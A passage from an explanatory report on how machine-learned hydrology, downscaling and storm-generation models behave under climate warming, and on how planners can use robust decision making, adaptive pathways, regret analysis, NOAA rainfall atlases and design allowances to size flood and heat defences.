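Wi and Steinschneider tested this by training each model once with each formula. They then raised the historical temperatures by 4 °C, left rain and incoming sunlight unchanged, and recalculated potential evapotranspiration. A model that responds to evaporative demand should lose less water with Priestley–Taylor than with Hamon. As expected, the process-based models' median flow fell by 6% to 9% with Priestley–Taylor and by 17% to 25% with Hamon. The LSTM's flow fell by 20% with Priestley–Taylor and by a similar amount with Hamon.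 It relied on temperature even though its inputs included sunlight and potential evapotranspiration.

They also tested two networks with physical constraints. The first conserves water. Its memory numbers are amounts of water, and all the rain must end up in the river, in storage or in a "trash cell" that stands for losses. This was not enough, because nothing limits how much water the network puts in the trash cell, and its losses still depended little on the formula. The second network sends any excess back to the river:

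flow = water released to the river + max(0, water in the trash cell − potential evapotranspiration).

With that limit, the network's losses closely followed those of the process-based models under both formulas. It scored 0.71 in the 71 unseen basins, almost the same as the LSTM, so the ordinary score did not indicate which of the two would respond badly to warming.

Nobody has observed a Great Lakes region 4 °C warmer, so the test compares models with other models. The process-based models take potential evapotranspiration as an input, and the constrained network uses the same input as a cap, so some of their agreement is built in. Separate research supports preferring the Priestley–Taylor formula, because it shows that temperature-based formulas overestimate drying under warming. Still, the LSTM responded almost identically to two quite different estimates of potential evapotranspiration,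 which is strong evidence that it had not learned the effect of that input.

The formulas in conventional models can cause the same problem. Ley, Bormann and Casper (2025) judged Haude's formula, another one for potential evaporation, questionable for climate change studies, although it had worked well in their region's recent climate. They also concluded that LSTMs need physical restrictions to behave plausibly beyond the range of their training data.

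### Do more basins solve the problem?

Training a network on data from both Canada and Florida exposes it to much warmer weather than training it on Canada alone. In the first warming test in *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2022), an LSTM trained on 15 Californian basins often predicted more runoff when temperature rose and precipitation stayed the same. Under those conditions, runoff should fall in basins without glaciers. A network trained on 531 basins across the United States made this error less often.

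When they ran that national network on 29 Great Lakes basins in 2024, however, it predicted a drop in flow of about 25%, even larger than the regional network's. Its training basins reached as far south as 26°N, so its training data already included such heat. But warm places also tend to be sunny, so adding them extends the range of temperatures without separating the effect of temperature from that of sunlight.

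Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*, reach the opposite conclusion about large networks. They compared four conventional river models with two LSTMs on 148 basins in northeastern North America. They trained one LSTM on those basins alone and the other on those plus 1,000 more, most of them warmer. In the test years, the LSTM trained on more basins had a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (another score on which 1 is perfect) of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the best conventional model. Both LSTMs responded less to a 20% change in precipitation than the conventional models did. They consider the LSTM trained on more basins better suited to climate impact studies, partly because it did better on "analogue" basins, existing places that stand in for a future climate.

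Their comparison can't settle the dispute over evaporation because neither the LSTMs nor the conventional models received sunlight data. The only weather inputs were daily temperatures, rain and snow. An analogue basin also has the sunshine of its own latitude, so a network could pass that test by using the link between heat and sunlight that fails under greenhouse warming. The study makes a good case that conventional models, each with a handful of parameters fitted to one basin, are a weak standard of truth.

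*Assessing the stability of LSTM runoff projections in Switzerland under climate scenarios* (Courvoisier, Kraft and colleagues, 2025) reports more reassuring results for averages. The study trained an LSTM on 96 basins, ran it to the end of the century under very high emissions using 14 climate projections, and compared it with PREVAH, a process-based model that also uses radiation, humidity and wind. The two models' yearly flows had a median correlation near 0.95, as high at the end of the century as today. Both models projected wetter winters and drier summers. The LSTM projected slightly more drying over the year as a whole, as one would expect from a small version of the temperature error, though the study did not test for that.

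*HydroTuring* found the opposite fault in a flood-forecasting LSTM. When the testers warmed the air by 3 °C, the network predicted less runoff in all five simulated weather records, but in three of them the drop was smaller than the benchmark's minimum. In the reported case, runoff fell by 0.088 mm for each extra millimetre of evaporative demand, compared with 0.20 mm in a simple model that conserves water exactly. The basin was invented and the testers had to construct some of the network's inputs, so the setup may explain part of the weak response.

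Across these tests, one network predicted more water under warming, two predicted too large a loss and one predicted too small a loss. The response can also depend on whether users update a basin's average temperature and dryness, which the network treats as fixed, for the warmer climate. Updating them strengthened the response in *HydroTuring*. In the Great Lakes, it made the three regional networks predict extra water in 15% to 40% of basins, while the national network stayed stable. Users can run the warming test on a network before using it for 2076, which requires only the historical weather with the temperatures changed.

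### Peak flows

Flood planners care about the largest flows, but an ordinary LSTM cannot predict flows above a certain maximum. Each value of *h* lies between −1 and 1, so the predicted flow cannot exceed the constant plus the sum of the absolute values of the 256 weights. Training fixes this maximum, much as it does for a random forest. Courvoisier and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Baste and colleagues in which an LSTM's predicted flow levelled off even before the rainfall exceeded the historical maximum. Their own Swiss network also gave lower annual peaks than PREVAH. The same flattening probably explains why the network in *HydroTuring* turned so little of the extra rain from its largest storms into runoff.

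Networks that conserve water release a share of what they store, so they have no such ceiling, but they can make other errors. *HydroTuring* tested five versions of one water-conserving network, saved at different points in its training. All five balanced their long-term water budgets to within 0.001% of precipitation, yet each failed between two and six other tests. In one version, enlarging a storm raised runoff by 1.17 times the rain added. A hybrid model with a process-based core passed the tests of warming and extreme rain but failed six others. Overall, the learned and hybrid models passed 74% of the tests that applied to them and the process-based models 76%, so a planner can't assume that either kind is physically sound.

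### Downscaling and the fixed link

Global climate models typically work on grids of 100 km or more, too coarse to show a valley. In statistical downscaling, an analyst pairs the coarse weather of each past day, *X*, with the local measurement for that day, *Y*, and fits

*Y* = *f*(*X*).

The analyst then applies *f* to the coarse weather in a climate projection, assuming that *f* stays the same. This is a weaker assumption than stationarity, because the weather can change by any amount as long as a given kind of day still produces the same local result.

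The assumption can fail because *X* leaves out something that is changing. For example, snow on the floor of an Alpine valley reflects sunlight and keeps the valley cool in April. If the snow has gone by then, the valley is warmer even when the air overhead is the same. And even if the true link holds, the fitted *f* may be wrong for days warmer than any in its training data, as happened with the neural networks in the Spanish experiment.

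CORDEX-ML-Bench, a recent benchmark by Rampal and colleagues, tests downscaling models against a regional physics-based model that it treats as the truth. In that simulation, the hottest day of the year warmed by about 2.3 °C in the Alps and New Zealand and 2.7 °C in South Africa between 1981–2000 and 2041–2060. Most of the 40 downscaling models trained only on 1961–1980 gave a rise of 1.5 to 2.0 °C, which was 0.3 to 0.8 °C too little depending on the region. Nearly all of them underestimated the warming, so averaging them would not help. Most of the models that were also trained on simulated weather for 2080–2099 came within 0.1 to 0.3 °C of the simulated rise.

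An error of half a degree in expected warming matters for a building. At the station with the bell curve, 2.3 °C of warming would raise the yearly chance of passing 39.7 °C from 1% to about 12%, or about once in 8 years. A planner who expected 1.8 °C would estimate a chance of about 8%, or about once in 13 years.

Heavy rain was harder to predict. The wettest day of the year became 7.5% wetter in the Alps and about 18% wetter in New Zealand and South Africa, while most of the models trained on the past predicted increases of 2% to 8%. A few predicted almost no change, or a decrease, in those two regions. Adding the simulated future to the training data raised the average estimate by about 5 percentage points, but most models still underestimated the increase.

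Scores on past weather poorly predicted which temperature model would do best later. Among the models trained only on the past, some that ranked high on 1981–2010 ranked low on 2041–2060, and others did the reverse. The rankings for rainfall changed less.

The improvement with future training data suggests that the temperature errors came mostly from inputs unlike those in the past training data, rather than from a changed link between coarse weather and local heat. If the same coarse weather had produced different local heat in the two periods, a model trained on both would have learned something in between and kept much of its error. This is not proof, because the model could have used warmer air aloft as a sign of lost snow or drier soil, neither of which was among its inputs.

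### Generated storms

A local rainfall record may not include the extreme storms needed to estimate risk. In 2018, when the US weather agency NOAA updated its Texas rainfall estimates to include Hurricane Harvey, its estimate of the 100-year daily rainfall around Houston rose by more than 3 inches (76 mm). Some researchers now use generative models to simulate storms missing from the record.

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a model called StormGen on hourly rainfall over southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024. A user normally gives it the first six hours of a storm and the features wanted, such as duration and peak rainfall. One network makes a best estimate of the rest of the storm. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step, then adds variation to all the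 remaining hours at once, so different noise produces different storms from the same beginning.

To test the model on storms more extreme than those it was trained on, Tsao and colleagues removed from the training data the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Harvey. They then generated 32 versions of each. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the versions, or about 11 of the 32, came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. For a 40-hour storm, that means a duration between 32 and 50 hours. The share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

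Part of that success came from the conditioning. The researchers started each version with the real storm's opening rainfall and specified an extreme storm, using a definition of "extreme" taken from the training data. They did not supply the withheld storm's duration or intensity, so the model had to predict how the storm would unfold, given that it would be extreme. They also withheld storms based on the combination of duration and intensity, so the training data could still include storms that were only very long or only very intense. Sun and colleagues gave FourCastNet a harder test by removing nearly all strong cyclones from its training data.

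For Harvey, the model received a single hour of rain, from about the time of landfall. It generated 64 versions of the storm, which lasted between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record. Over two flood-prone watersheds north of downtown Houston, the median version dropped 268 mm in the first 24 hours, while the reference figure was 168 mm. The paper's abstract calls this a successful reconstruction of Harvey's totals, which overstates the result because the median was 60% above the reference. The reference itself comes from one-hour forecasts by a NOAA weather model rather than direct measurements.

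StormGen's storms tend to be longer and wetter than real ones. Tsao and colleagues treat the generated storms as scenarios, not as extra years of record, and say that their frequency needs calibration before anyone uses them to estimate return levels. The model takes no temperature or greenhouse gas input, so its storms reflect the climate of 2015–2024, and a planner who wants storms for 2076 must add the effect of warming separately.

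The scenarios can still be useful for testing a drainage system. Tsao and colleagues scaled 39 past rainfall patterns to the same 429 mm in 24 hours and ran them through a simple model of the two watersheds. The middle 80% of peak flows ranged from about 4,100 to 10,100 cubic metres per second, while a standard storm that falls evenly over the area gave about 4,600. Where and when the rain falls can therefore double the peak flow. The paper also reports that adding scenarios to a short list of past storms makes the list represent later floods better. But the detailed account of that experiment describes the added scenarios as altered historical storms, not StormGen's output, so it doesn't show how much StormGen would help.

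### Wildfire

The Californian wildfire models of Chou and colleagues predict damage from weather. Their error was larger for the end-of-century climate only because the inputs changed, since the model that simulated the fires used the same relationship between conditions and extreme fire growth in every climate.

With real fires, the relationship between weather and fire risk could also shift. If repeated burning thins the vegetation, or fire crews change their tactics, the same hot, dry day will carry a different risk. The test excluded such shifts by design, which is another reason the real error could be larger.

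The table sets out the best available test for each type of local model.

| Model type | What shifts | Best available test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| River-flow LSTM, average flow | Heat arrives without extra sunlight | Past weather made 4 °C warmer, Great Lakes | Flow falls 20%, compared with 6–9% in process-based models |
| River-flow network with water and evaporation limits | Heat arrives without extra sunlight | Past weather made 4 °C warmer, Great Lakes | Close to the process-based models |
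| River-flow LSTM, extreme storms | Rainfall goes beyond the record | Invented storms up to ten times the largest | 7% of the added rain becomes runoff |
| Downscaling trained on the past | Coarse weather leaves the training range, and the local link may change | Perfect-model test in three regions | Rise in the hottest day 0.3–0.8 °C too small |
| Downscaling trained on past and simulated future | Coarse weather falls between the two training periods | Perfect-model test in three regions | Rise in the hottest day mostly within 0.1–0.3 °C, rise in heavy rain still too small |
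| Storm generator | Storms combine greater length and intensity than in training | 96 withheld storm windows | For a typical storm, 34.4% of versions match duration and peak within a factor of 1.25; no test of warming |
| Wildfire growth models | Days become hotter and drier | Simulated fires with a fixed relationship | Error five times as large at the end of the century as in the pre-industrial climate |

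## What this means for adaptation planning

When a flood manager in the Great Lakes raises the temperatures in past weather records by 4 °C, one model projects a fall in river flow of about 6% and another projects 20%. No measurement can show which is closer before the flood defences have to be built. Suraje Dessai, Mike Hulme, Robert Lempert and Roger Pielke argued in *Climate Prediction: A Limit to Adaptation?* (2009) that planners should not wait for an answer. Climate models may never give accurate local forecasts, but planners can still look for measures that work acceptably across a wide range of climates.

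Dessai and Hulme concluded in *Does Climate Adaptation Policy Need Probabilities?* (2004) that the answer depends on the decision and the time scale. Milly and colleagues leave room for planning both with and without probabilities. Some uses of projections need probabilities and an estimate of the models' errors. In other cases, an analyst can take the most extreme projections, or invent worse ones, and look for failures that a city has to avoid however unlikely they are.

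In *Strategies to Adapt to an Uncertain Climate Change* (2009), the economist Stéphane Hallegatte recommends measures that help in any climate, such as fixing leaky pipes, and measures that people can change later. Where change is difficult, he recommends cheap safety margins. He gives the example of Copenhagen, where water managers sized new drains for 70% more runoff than the city had at the time. Nobody had calculated that figure precisely, but installing a bigger pipe at the start costs little more and avoids an expensive replacement later.

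### Robust decisions and adaptive pathways

Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed a procedure called robust decision making. It runs in the opposite direction from a forecast, starting with a plan and looking for the climates that would defeat it:

1. Planners list the measures they could take, the conditions they cannot control (rainfall, population, building costs) and the results they would accept, such as a limit on yearly flood damage.
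2. Analysts calculate how each plan performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those conditions, without assigning probabilities to them.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails. A levee might fail whenever peak flows rise by more than 15% and people keep building behind it.
4. They change the plan to remove that weakness and run the calculation again.
5. They compare the cost of the surviving plans, and only then ask whether the remaining failure conditions are plausible enough to pay to avoid.

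The planner then only needs to know whether a rise in peak flow of more than 15% by 2076 is plausible, which is easier to estimate with climate models than the peak flow itself.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues include timing in adaptation planning in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). They identify the conditions under which each measure stops meeting its objective, called its tipping point, and use projections to estimate when those conditions could occur. They then map which measures can follow others, choose a sequence and decide what to monitor.

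Suppose a sea barrier works until the sea has risen by 50 cm, and its replacement takes 20 years to plan and build. If the sea could rise by as much as 1 cm a year, it could rise 20 cm in that time, so the city must commit to the replacement when the rise reaches 30 cm. That would take 30 years at 1 cm a year, or 75 years at 4 mm a year. The city can time its decision by watching its tide gauge, so it doesn't need to know today which rate will occur.

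London's flood plan for the Thames ties a sequence of measures to sea level. In 2023 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, revised the plan and brought the date for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier forward from 2065 to 2050.

### A barrier that can grow

An example shows when flexibility is worth paying for. A town can build a low barrier for 10 units of money, a high one for 18, or an extendable one for 12 that costs another 8 to raise. If the climate shifts, the low barrier allows 30 units of damage, while the high barrier and the raised one allow none. Regret is the extra cost of a choice compared with the best choice for the climate that occurs.

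| Barrier | Cost if no shift | Cost if the climate shifts | Expected cost if the chance of a shift is *p* | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 40 | 10 + 30*p* | 22 |
| High | 18 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| Extendable | 12 | 20 | 12 + 8*p* | 2 |

The extendable barrier has a lower expected cost than the low one when 22*p* exceeds 2, or *p* is above about 9%. It beats the high one when 8*p* is less than 6, or *p* is below 75%. A town whose advisers put the chance of a shift anywhere from 10% to 70% can therefore build the extendable barrier without agreeing on a single estimate. The extendable barrier also has the smallest worst-case regret, a measure that doesn't depend on *p*.

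The argument weakens quickly if the warning can come too late. Let *q* be the chance that, if the climate shifts, the town raises the barrier only after the damage is done. The expected cost then becomes 12 + *p*(8 + 22*q*), not counting the cost of raising the barrier late.

| Chance that the warning comes too late | Extendable barrier is cheapest if the chance of a shift is |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% to 75% |
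| 25% | 12% to 44% |
| 50% | 18% to 32% |
| above about 66% | never |

Regret is even more sensitive. With a late warning, the extendable barrier costs 42, a regret of 24, which makes it the worst of the three choices. The rule of minimising the largest regret ignores probabilities, so it then requires switching to the high barrier even if a late warning is very unlikely, which is a good reason not to rely on regret alone.

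The town can build the taller barrier later only if someone keeps the land it would need free of houses. If houses have filled that land, the town has paid 12 for a low barrier that it could have had for 10.

Money spent later also costs less in today's terms. If the shift would come in 30 years and the town discounts future costs at 3% a year, raising the barrier costs 3.3 in today's money and the damage costs 12.4. The extendable barrier is then cheaper than the high one whatever the probability of a shift, but the low one is the cheapest of the three until that probability reaches 22%.

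### Noticing the shift

How late a warning comes depends on what the planner monitors. For example, a hospital might plan to add cooling once the hottest day of the year has, in two years out of 20, passed 39.7 °C, the 100-year temperature at the station discussed earlier. In an unchanged climate, this rule would trigger the work needlessly in only 1.7% of 20-year periods. But after 1 °C of warming, which more than triples the yearly chance of passing 39.7 °C, it would trigger the work in only about 15% of such periods.

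The hospital could instead average the hottest day of each of the 20 years and act when that average is high enough. If the threshold is set so that false alarms are just as rare, and the old average is known accurately, this rule detects the same warming about 55% of the time. Rare events are a poor warning signal because there are so few of them. Global temperature would give a faster warning because it varies much less from year to year than the temperature at a single station.

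River floods have no trigger as good. As the argument over stationarity showed, noise can obscure a trend for decades, and an extendable barrier is a worse choice if the flood record continues to obscure it. Milly and colleagues call continued observation "critical" in a changing climate for this reason. Closing a town's river gauge to save money in effect raises *q*.

### The range still comes from a model

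All of these methods still need climate models to help decide which futures are worth testing. An analyst can raise rainfall by 10%, 20% and 30% without a model, but needs a reason to stop at 30%. In the barrier example, adding a third future in which floods top even the raised barrier would change every number, but a reader could not tell from the table that this future is missing.

Learned models could give planners too narrow a range of plausible futures. Nearly all the downscaling models trained only on past data underestimated the warming of the hottest day, so a planner who relied on their spread would have tested a cooling system against climates that were nearly all too mild.

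A range that is too narrow also distorts the size of a safety margin. Suppose a city is enlarging a drain that it cannot easily replace. Each percentage point of capacity that it turns out not to need costs 1, and each point that it lacks costs 4. The expected cost is lowest when the chance that the drain is big enough equals

4 / (4 + 1) = 80%.

A city that accepts a one-in-five chance of a drain being too small should add about 19% to the drain's capacity if the projected rise in heavy rain follows a bell curve with a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If its models' projections are too similar and give a standard deviation of 4 points, the city will add only 15%, and the chance that the drain is too small will be about one in three.

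The same formula can be used to estimate the cost of overcaution. If spare capacity cost as much as missing capacity, the best addition would be 12%, and adding more would waste money on average. Money spent on an oversized levee in one town also can't be used to build a levee that another town lacks. So a planner who always uses the worst projection is making an assumption about the relative costs of spare and missing capacity, usually without stating it.

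### Official design standards

Most engineers look up design values in official tables instead of calculating them. In the United States, the table for rain is NOAA Atlas 14, which gives the depth of rain expected over periods from minutes to weeks for each yearly probability. It assumes that these probabilities don't change over time, and city and state rules refer to it. Parts of it date from 2004, according to NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026).

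Bringing the record up to date can change rainfall estimates substantially. The 2018 update that raised Houston's 100-year rainfall also raised the 24-hour figure for the Austin region by as much as 3 inches, to as much as 13, without using climate projections (Insurance Journal, 2018). Some of the old estimates had used data more than 50 years old. Checking the record for errors matters too. At Murfreesboro, North Carolina, an observer wrote down 11.10 inches during Hurricane Floyd in 1999, but the archive listed 1.10. NOAA's staff found the mistake while searching for missing storms.

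The replacement, Atlas 15, will drop stationarity. NOAA describes two volumes. Volume 1 estimates today's probabilities and allows for trends in the observations. Volume 2 multiplies those estimates by factors from downscaled climate models:

future design rainfall = present design rainfall × (model's future rainfall / model's past rainfall).

If Volume 1 gives 10 inches for the 100-year storm, and a model's 100-year storm grows from 8 inches to 9, the new value is 10 × 9/8, or 11.25 inches. The model was too dry by a fifth, but the error cancels because it affects both halves of the ratio. A bias that grows with warming would not cancel, and neither would an error in the downscaling, the weak point of this method. In January 2026, USGS's *Revised CMIP6-LOCA2 (v20240915) precipitation extreme metrics from 1950-2100* replaced a set of US rainfall figures whose extremes were 5–10% too low.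 That error is about the size of the change some planners are trying to estimate.

Volume 2 will list its values by global warming level, from 1.5 to 5 °C in half-degree steps, according to the questionnaire NOAA prepared for reviewers. The values will show the rainfall to expect at each level, but planners will have to estimate when the world will reach it. At the present pace of 0.27 °C per decade, warming would reach 2 °C around 2048 and about 2.7 °C by 2076, so the designer of a drain meant to last fifty years should look at the values for 2.5 and 3 °C.

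NOAA's Atlas 15 is late. *After Brief Delay, NOAA’s Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, gave 2025 as the date for preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states. NOAA later moved the date to the beginning of 2026, and in May 2026 it expected to release the estimates by September. Atlas 14 remains the national standard until the final version of Atlas 15 is published, after a 60-day public review.

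Politics caused some of the uncertainty. In spring 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered a review of Volume 2, according to the Daily Herald's *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall*. In June, Bridget Smith (2025) of NOAA told floodplain managers that the full release would have one volume, without projections. Work resumed in July, about two weeks after floods in Texas killed more than 130 people. The halt lasted barely a week according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Good news for engineers* (2025), about a month according to ASFPM, and several months according to the Daily Herald.

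Volume 1 alone would improve on Atlas 14, but it describes only the present. Jeremy Porter of First Street told the Daily Herald that the volume "will be out of date very quickly". First Street makes its own risk projections, so it has an interest in saying this, but the arithmetic supports his claim for anything meant to last 50 years.

Some states have gone ahead without the atlas. Since 2023, New Jersey has required developers to manage runoff from both today's storms and those projected through 2100, according to ANJEC's *Stormwater Management*, a guide for local environmental commissions. For Florida, USGS's *Development of Projected Depth-Duration-Frequency Curves* (2025) gives change factors at 242 Atlas 14 stations for two periods, 2020–59 and 2050–89. An engineer can multiply a station's Atlas 14 value by the factor for the relevant period.

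England has used percentage allowances for years. The Environment Agency lists how much to add to peak flows in each group of river catchments for different future periods. In its 2021 version, the "central" allowance is the middle of the range of projections, the "higher central" is the 70th percentile and the "upper end" is the 95th. The central allowance generally applies to houses in flood zones, and the higher central to essential infrastructure.

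By the drain formula, the 50th percentile is right only if too little protection costs no more than too much, and the 70th only if too little costs about 2.3 times as much. That ratio seems low for a house. Designers in England also add other margins, such as raised floors, so the allowance is only part of the protection. Still, percentiles let planners see how cautious an allowance is, which they cannot tell from a single recommended number.

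The standards can also reduce overcaution. Dan Walker, a geologist who co-chairs a joint NOAA-ASCE task force, told ASCE that a detailed analysis may find little change in some places, or change in the opposite direction, so engineers there "could very well be overdesigning". A uniform national surcharge of 20% would not account for these local differences.

### Commercial risk scores

Homebuyers, lenders and insurers increasingly rely on risk scores that private companies calculate for individual buildings. Jochen Schubert, Katharine Mach and Brett Sanders tested such data in *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management* (2024). They compared First Street's flood data for Los Angeles with their own model, which represents the city's drains in more detail. The two had about a one in four chance of agreeing on which properties were at risk. Their estimates of the people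 and property exposed in single municipalities differed by factors of 4 to 18.

The detailed model could also be wrong, and the test covered a single county whose flood channels make it unusually hard to model. But the models disagree about flooding in the present climate, even without a projection for 2050, because they differ on drainage, terrain and defences. In *Let's Get Physical* (2022), Linda Hain, Julian Kölbel and Markus Leippold compared six providers' risk scores for companies and found that they also diverged substantially.

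In 2024 Zillow, a large US property website, announced that it would show First Street's scores on its listings. In 2025 the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which supplies listings to such sites, publicly questioned the scores' accuracy and complained that they could make a home less desirable. It pointed to high flood scores in places that had not flooded for 40 or 50 years. By the end of November 2025 Zillow had removed the scores and linked to First Street's site instead.

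First Street replied that its models are based on peer-reviewed science, and that hiding a risk only means buyers discover it after the purchase instead of before. The company also said it had given its highest wildfire ratings to more than 90% of the homes that burned in Los Angeles in January 2025.

Neither side's evidence is strong. A house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding has a 61% chance of staying dry for 50 years, so 50 dry years do not show that its risk score was wrong. High ratings on the homes that burned are also weak evidence, because a map that rated every home in the county as extreme would have covered all of them. A fair test would also count the highly rated homes that did not burn, just as forecasters score their models on ordinary days as well as record ones.

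Spencer Glendon (2026), in *Equinox greetings*, an essay for the climate education group Probable Futures, advises readers to "seek accuracy, and distrust precision". A precise archer's arrows land close together, even if they all miss the centre. A climate risk score for a single address is precise in this sense. A house buyer can reasonably take a high score as a reason to ask about drains, past claims and insurance, but such scores are not reliable enough for a city to use in deciding which streets to protect.

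### What to ask of a learned model

The evidence a planner should demand depends on how far ahead the decision looks.

| Use | Reasonable job for a learned model | Evidence to ask for | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings days ahead | Probabilities of heat, storms and floods | Proper scores on all days, against local stations, over several recent years, with false alarms counted | A physics-based ensemble with statistical correction |
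| Present-day hazard | Many samples of rare events | Return periods that match long physics-based runs and pooled regional records | A fitted extreme value curve: location following global temperature for heat, fixed with wide limits for floods |
| Hazard 10–30 years ahead | Local detail for projected conditions | Good results on withheld later decades, and in simulated futures from more than one physics-based model | Present-day values multiplied by official change factors |
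| Hazard at the end of the century | Cheap copies of physics-based simulations | The right response to warmer seas and to carbon dioxide, varied separately, in conditions left out of training | A wide range of scenarios, with defences that people can extend |

The evidence for learned models is strongest for warnings, because forecasters can check them within days and keep the physics-based ensemble running alongside. The city needs a stated 10% chance to mean 10%. If opening cooling centres costs 1 and avoids a loss of 10 when the heat comes, the city should open them whenever the chance exceeds 10%. In the 2022 test, the physics-based ensemble forecast the most extreme heat records about eight times as often as they occurred. If a stated 10% is really 1.2%, the city spends 1 each time to avoid an average loss of 0.12. After enough false alarms, people also learn to stay at home. Whether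 the probabilities are too high or too low, the remedy is to check them against what happened locally. A health department can do this after a few summers for moderate heat, but not for the rarest heat.

**Present-day hazard.** A learned model can generate thousands of synthetic years, but planners should ask how often its extremes occur before looking at how big they are. Lancelin and colleagues' emulator was good at picking out promising heatwaves but gave the wrong return periods on its own. Generated storms can also be too wet, as the generated versions of Hurricane Harvey were. Sizing a drain for a storm that is 60% too wet wastes money, while underestimating the rain raises the risk of flooding. Generated storms are still useful for finding which underpass floods first, because that doesn't require a probability.

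Over the next ten to thirty years, errors in a model's response to warming matter less than uncertainty about today's extremes. At the station with the bell curve, 40 years of data give an estimate of the present 100-year level with a standard error of about 0.6 °C. At the current pace, the next 20 years will bring 0.54 °C of warming, so a model that gets this wrong by 30% adds an error of 0.16 °C. Better estimates of today's extremes, from pooled stations or long simulations, would therefore help a school or a clinic more than a better projection would. A model that cools the land when the sea warms would still be unsuitable, because its error would be larger than the entire trend.

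If the end of the century brings 3 °C of further warming, the same 30% error grows to 0.9 °C and exceeds the error from the short record. At that range, a learned model is only as good as the simulations it learned from, but it can still be useful. Doug McNeall told Tandon that emulating physics-based models could make climate risk information far more accessible and affordable, which would let a small town test its plans against many simulated futures instead of one or two. Emulators of several different physics-based models would serve the town better than a thousand runs of one emulator, which would mostly repeat the same answer.

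The fallback for 2100 also depends on what the town is building. The town can raise a levee later, when it has more information, if it keeps the land beside it free. A railway tunnel's entrance or a hospital's basement floor is much harder to raise, so paying for a margin like Copenhagen's at the start is usually the better choice.
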